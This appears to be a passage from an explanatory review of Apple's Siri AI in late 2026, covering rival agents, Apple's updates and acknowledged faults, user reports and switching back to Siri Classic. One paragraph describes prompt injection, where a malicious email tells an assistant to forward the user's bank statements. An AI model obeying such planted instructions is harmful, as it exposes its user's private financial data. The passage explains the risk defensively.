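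Agents can work without developers' help, but they still need developers' consent. Siegler notes that Amazon has blocked other companies' agents, including Muse. A Muse user trying to order the paper towels may therefore be no better off than someone with Siri AI.

### In defence of a smaller job

Viticci lists three advantages of Siri AI that no rival iPhone app can copy: it is part of the device, it can use information about the device's owner, and it can act in the apps people already use. Claude, Anthropic's assistant, can also work with Reminders, for example, but only through an older and more limited connection. Siri AI can fetch the tasks in particular sections of a list, though when Viticci tried this, it also included a task from another section. Engadget typed the series name "Black Clover" into Siri AI and got the episode the reviewer had last been watching on the streaming service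 Crunchyroll, something ChatGPT and Claude can't do.

A Cult of Mac tester's conversation with the June beta gives a fair idea of what Apple intended Siri AI to do. The tester asked about a Phoebe Bridgers concert in Detroit, then how to get tickets, then for a reminder when the ticket lottery opened, and finally for one of her new singles. Siri AI handled all four requests. An agent app might also have entered the lottery, but many people would be content with the reminder.

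TechRadar's *I compared Siri AI to Gemini on Android* describes an initial distrust of Siri AI for offering no choice of model. That changed once swiping down and typing a question or an app's name became a habit, repeated dozens of times a day without thinking. Tom's Guide's *Apple says Siri doesn't need to beat ChatGPT* reports that Ternus made a similar case in an October interview, arguing that Siri doesn't have to win the race for intelligence. Apple's models are behind, so he has an interest in saying this. In MacStories, Viticci expects Siri AI to be a success, but he makes a good case that ordinary users will care about the difference. He believes they can tell when an assistant is useful and will compare Siri AI with ChatGPT.

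Users also have to place a lot of trust in agents. Sacra's *Preinstalled Siri Reduces Third-Party Access*, an analysis of Instinct for investors, describes users giving another company broad access to their inboxes, chats and screen recordings. It suggests that a good enough Siri would give most people less reason to do so. Siegler sees privacy fears as the obstacle Meta has to overcome with Muse.

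The dinner shows one way this access could go wrong. A malicious email could contain instructions meant for the assistant, such as to forward the user's bank statements. Siri AI reads emails too, so it isn't immune. But an assistant that only drafts messages gives its owner a chance to notice a problem, while one that sends email and spends money unprompted may not. In its dispute with the EU over opening the iPhone to such assistants, Apple warns that their risks are growing quickly. Apple has a commercial interest in saying so, but the warning may still be true.

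### Apple's own plans for an agent

Apple doesn't seem to regard Siri's smaller role as permanent. In June, Craig Federighi, its head of software, told reporters that it was "very early days" for agents that handle long tasks, according to Axios' *Apple's Siri AI is both cool and 2 years too late* (2026). By November, Bloomberg's Mark Gurman was reporting that Apple was exploring a Siri that could work on ongoing jobs without a new command for every step. MacDailyNews' *Apple explores agentic AI for Siri so it can finish tasks* (2026) links this work to iOS 28. 송's Korean summary of Gurman's report, *애플 시리, 이르면 내년 스스로 목표 쫓는 AI 에이전트로 변신…CEO가 ‘가속’ 압박* (2026), adds that Ternus had pressed Federighi to speed up. Later that month, Pandey (2026), in *Apple wants to turn Siri into your personal AI agent*, found job listings for such a project.

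Faisal cites Gurman's estimate that the fully autonomous version will arrive in late 2027 at the earliest, which would be more than a year after Muse and Dots came out. *Apple's AI agent may arrive too late as rivals race ahead* (Chawake, 2026) blames Apple's slow release cycle. Meta has moved much faster, releasing Muse's new model, Wonder, about a month after the app itself.

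## Apple's fixes and the option to return to the old Siri

An agent that arrives in late 2027 won't help users whose Siri AI can't turn on the lights now. They can wait for Apple to fix it or go back to the old Siri. By late November, Apple had released one major update with changes to Siri AI and was testing another. Both updates consist mostly of new features, and it is hard to tell which of the original complaints either one fixes.

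### The updates since September

Apple released the major update, iOS 27.2, on 26 October. *iOS 27.2 now available* (Miller, 2026) dates the first beta to 16 September, two days after iOS 27 itself and four days before Mayo published his list of complaints. So iOS 27.2 can't have started as a response to that list, although Apple had almost six weeks between the first beta and the release to add fixes.

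Most iPhones never had iOS 27.1 because Apple made it only for the iPhone Duo, which came out the week before iOS 27.2. *iOS 27.2 and iPadOS 27.2* (Tsai, 2026) also lists a smaller update, iOS 27.0.1, from late September. The Watch apparently went straight from watchOS 27 to watchOS 27.2, since *watchOS 27.2* (Tsai, 2026) lists nothing in between. These were all finished releases, but Siri AI remained in beta.

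On the iPhone, the main change to Siri AI in iOS 27.2 was the five new languages. The Messages app also gained AI suggestions for quick actions in Calendar and Reminders. The Watch update released the same day brought more changes to Siri AI. According to Apple's notes, quoted by Christoffel (2026) in *watchOS 27.2 available now for Apple Watch, here’s what’s new*, Siri AI can now recall details from earlier conversations, such as restaurants it recommended the previous week. It can also draw on more sources, including voicemails, photos attached to messages and the names of people attending a calendar event.

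Another addition, Excluded Apps, lets people choose which apps Siri and search can use. It is useful for privacy, but it may also be a new cause of missing results. Someone who excludes Notes and forgets could later conclude that Siri AI has failed to index their notes.

Of Apple's changes, the speed increase comes closest to answering a complaint. Levytam and Chawake (2026), in *watchOS 27.2 makes Siri AI faster and smarter on Apple Watch*, both report faster replies on the Watch. A modest gain wouldn't be enough for everyone, though. Even if replies took half as long, Dave Pearson's 20-second wait would still be ten seconds, about the time it takes to set a timer by hand.

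Apple can reverse an unpopular change quickly. In watchOS 27, double-clicking the Digital Crown, the Watch's dial, no longer showed recent apps. On 21 September, a week after the release, Mendes (2026) reported in *watchOS 27.2 beta 2 restores App Switcher with a new gesture* that the feature was coming back. None of the complaints about Siri AI involves such a clear change and reversal.

Apple released iOS 27.2.1 on 9 November. According to MacRumors' *Here's What Apple Fixed in iOS 27.2.1 and macOS 27.2.1* (2026), it fixes security problems, mostly in AirPlay and Bluetooth. One of the other problems could let an attacker join a group chat and receive its messages, so the update is worth installing, but it is unlikely to improve Siri AI.

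Apple is leaving two of the larger gaps until iOS 27.3. On 3 November, Hardy (2026) reported in *Siri AI opens to third-party apps in iOS 27.3 beta* that developers could begin connecting their apps to Siri AI. This supports Faisal's report that third-party actions were still in a preview. It also suggests that, seven weeks after the launch, many of the actions Apple had promised for "soon" weren't ready for ordinary users. According to *What's New in iOS 27.3 Beta 2* (Levytam, 2026), the second beta adds access to Health data and lets Siri AI take account of a whole webpage in Safari. It also adds the daily limits on AI use and their iCloud+ tiers. Without a clear message, people who reach their limit may mistake it for another connection error.

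On 22 November, *5 iOS 27.3 changes coming to your Apple devices by 2027* (Espósito, 2026) still described these Siri AI improvements as upcoming.

### What Apple has acknowledged

Apple was working on the Spotlight index before it released iOS 27. Its one-sentence entry for iOS 26.6 in *About iOS 26 Updates* mentions bug fixes and security updates, and adds that the update "optimizes the Spotlight index to prepare for iOS 27". Apple doesn't explain in the entry what, if anything, was wrong with the index, or whether people who skipped iOS 26.6 had to wait longer for Siri AI to find their things.

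Most of Apple's acknowledgements come from elsewhere, such as its engineers' replies on the developer forum. The table summarizes the evidence. "Unknown" means that no source settles the question, so Apple may have fixed some of these faults without announcing it.

| Complaint | When people reported it | Apple's acknowledgement | Relevant update | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Something went wrong" errors | Summer to 1 October | Partial: an engineer passed on a bug report | Unknown | Unknown for the message; silent failures on 8 November |
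| Slow replies on iPhone | September | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, 1 November |
| Slow replies on Apple Watch | July to September | Indirect: Apple promised faster replies | watchOS 27.2 | Unknown |
| Watch timers that fail or start late | July to September | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Lists, alarms and lights that Siri AI can't find | September | Partial: Apple gave advice on slow indexing | Unknown | Incomplete lists and failed light commands, 9 November |
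| Demands to unlock the phone | September | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, 9 November |
| Setup that never finishes | Summer to 15 September | Yes, as a "known issue" | iOS 27, according to Apple Support | Yes, 15 September |
| No access to Health data | June to September | Yes | iOS 27.3, in beta | Unknown |
| Few actions in other companies' apps | September | Yes, with more promised "soon" | iOS 27.3, in beta | Unknown |
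| Spotlight showing one result | 1 October | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Missing Proofread command | By 1 October | Partial: Apple asked for a bug report | Unknown | Unknown |
| Storage above Apple's stated maximum | September | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Apple clearly acknowledged only three of the 12 problems, and two of those are missing features. Companies can more easily admit that a feature isn't ready than that a finished one doesn't work. The third is the setup fault, the one problem where a promised fix is known to have failed for at least one person.

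The 9 November entries rest on undated Reddit posts, so they can't show that iOS 27.2 failed to help.

A bigger problem with using updates to tell when Apple fixed something is that most Siri AI requests depend on Apple's servers, where Apple can add capacity or replace a model without sending anything to the phone. A connection error could disappear or return without an update.

This makes "it got better after 27.2" weaker evidence than it sounds. The phone might have finished indexing that week, or the servers might have been less busy. A fairer test would compare two similar phones on the same network, one running iOS 27 and the other iOS 27.2. If the same ten commands were faster only on the updated phone, the update probably caused the improvement. If both phones had become faster since September, the improvement more likely came from the servers.

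### Follow-up reports from November

In *4 Disadvantages Of Using The New Siri (And How To Switch Back)*, published by SlashGear on 1 November, Wirth (2026) calls Siri AI the best feature of iOS 27 for its handling of complex tasks, but suggests that many people turn it off because of how it handles simple ones, such as switching on lights and setting reminders. These simple tasks make up most of Wirth's requests, and the old Siri did them almost instantly. Wirth's anecdotal impression is that requests now take at least twice as long, and sometimes much longer.

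Wirth also tried dozens of commands with the phone in airplane mode, and none worked. This was a worse result than in Cunningham's offline test on the Mac, where most requests failed. Controlling lights usually requires a network, but setting a reminder doesn't, so Wirth's test is good evidence that Siri AI needs a connection even for tasks that involve only the phone.

The test doesn't show why Siri AI is slow. Wirth suspects both the small model on the phone and the round trip to Apple's servers. As with Pearson's watch, the round trip alone is probably too short to cause a delay of several seconds. Timing the same command on fast Wi-Fi and on a weak mobile signal would show how much the connection matters.

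Persaud, writing for BGR on 8 November, got much better results with her own data. When she asked Siri AI to confirm the dates and location of a holiday, it found them in her emails within seconds. With the booking on her screen, she then asked about transport from the airport, and Siri AI found a friend's group chat message confirming that the transfer was free. Viticci couldn't get this kind of search to work in July, but another tester already could in June, so Persaud's results aren't clear evidence that Siri AI has improved.

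Her problems with Siri were more basic. Besides not responding to some requests, Siri often answered from her iPhone when she was speaking to her watch, sometimes even with the phone in another room. The wrong device also answered before Siri AI. She gets around this by holding down the Digital Crown, which makes the watch respond.

At other times the watch ignored her with the iPhone "nowhere in sight", and she has shouted "Hey Siri!" at her wrist in the street. If the phone was at home, the cause may be that Siri AI on the Watch relies on a nearby iPhone, but that wouldn't explain the problem if the phone was in her bag. The Digital Crown could help identify the cause here as well. If Siri answers when she holds it down but not when she says "Hey Siri", the watch is probably not detecting the phrase.

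Stinson relied on Reddit posts for the BGR article of 9 November. The article lists two improvements from iOS 27.2, additional languages and a better memory for preferences and past conversations. Neither would fix the error that left groceries off the shopper's list. On 27 November, a month after iOS 27.2, Adorno still counted Siri AI among the five most annoying things about iOS 27.

BGR and SlashGear have the same publisher, Static Media, so the four articles are less independent than they look. But Wirth and Persaud describe their own experience, and both still had trouble getting Siri AI to do simple things promptly. Wirth wrote only six days after iOS 27.2 came out, so some of Wirth's slow requests may have come before the update.

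### Switching to Siri Classic

Anyone who mainly wants timers, reminders and lights can return to the old Siri. According to Stinson, users do this by turning Siri off and on again in Settings, then choosing Siri Classic. Cunningham, whom Tsai quotes, describes a similar choice on the Mac, where users who leave the Siri AI beta can either use Siri Classic or turn Siri off entirely. The labels may vary slightly between devices and versions.

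In either case, the old Spotlight comes back on the Mac. For someone who misses the full list of results, that may be the best reason to switch, even if they never speak to Siri. The old Siri could also answer requests about Health data and pass a question to ChatGPT on command, so both should work again. Simple commands will probably be faster. Users can easily repeat the offline test by putting the phone in airplane mode and asking Siri Classic for a timer.

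Users who return to the old Siri give up natural conversation, answers about what is on the screen, and searches like Persaud's. This is a big loss for anyone who uses Siri as Pogue does. Some Reddit users who preferred the old Siri planned to ask other chatbots their harder questions, which works well for general knowledge but is less convenient for finding a hotel confirmation in Apple's Mail app.

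Switching to Siri Classic doesn't undo the rest of the update. The AI models still take up storage, and the changes to Proofread presumably remain, because they are part of Writing Tools.

Watch owners may have to choose between quick timers on the Watch and Siri AI on the phone. The Watch needs the phone for Siri AI, so changing the phone to Siri Classic should bring the old Siri back on the Watch too. Other devices probably depend less on the phone, since one beta tester's iPad ran Siri AI without it. People should therefore be able to keep Siri AI on a Mac or iPad while using Siri Classic on the phone.

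People whose only worry is privacy can keep Siri AI and restrict its access to their data, but they will lose some of its more useful answers.

### The beta label

Apple planned a way back to the old Siri before the public had used the new one. PhoneArena's *Apple is reportedly slipping a quiet warning into your iPhone about Siri* described both the beta label and the switch for leaving the beta while iOS 27 still existed only in internal builds. These dates don't support reading Siri Classic as an admission that the launch went badly.

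PhoneArena's writer thinks the label gives Apple a "graceful out" if the assistant disappoints, but Apple may have offered the switch simply to spare people a forced change. The label does show that Apple wasn't ready to call Siri AI finished, even while advertising it as "profoundly more capable". Apple lets people return to the old Siri, though they can no longer turn off Apple Intelligence as a whole.

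According to Stinson, as of 9 November Apple had not confirmed when Siri AI would leave beta. The original Siri also carried a beta label until 2013, and people used it every day.
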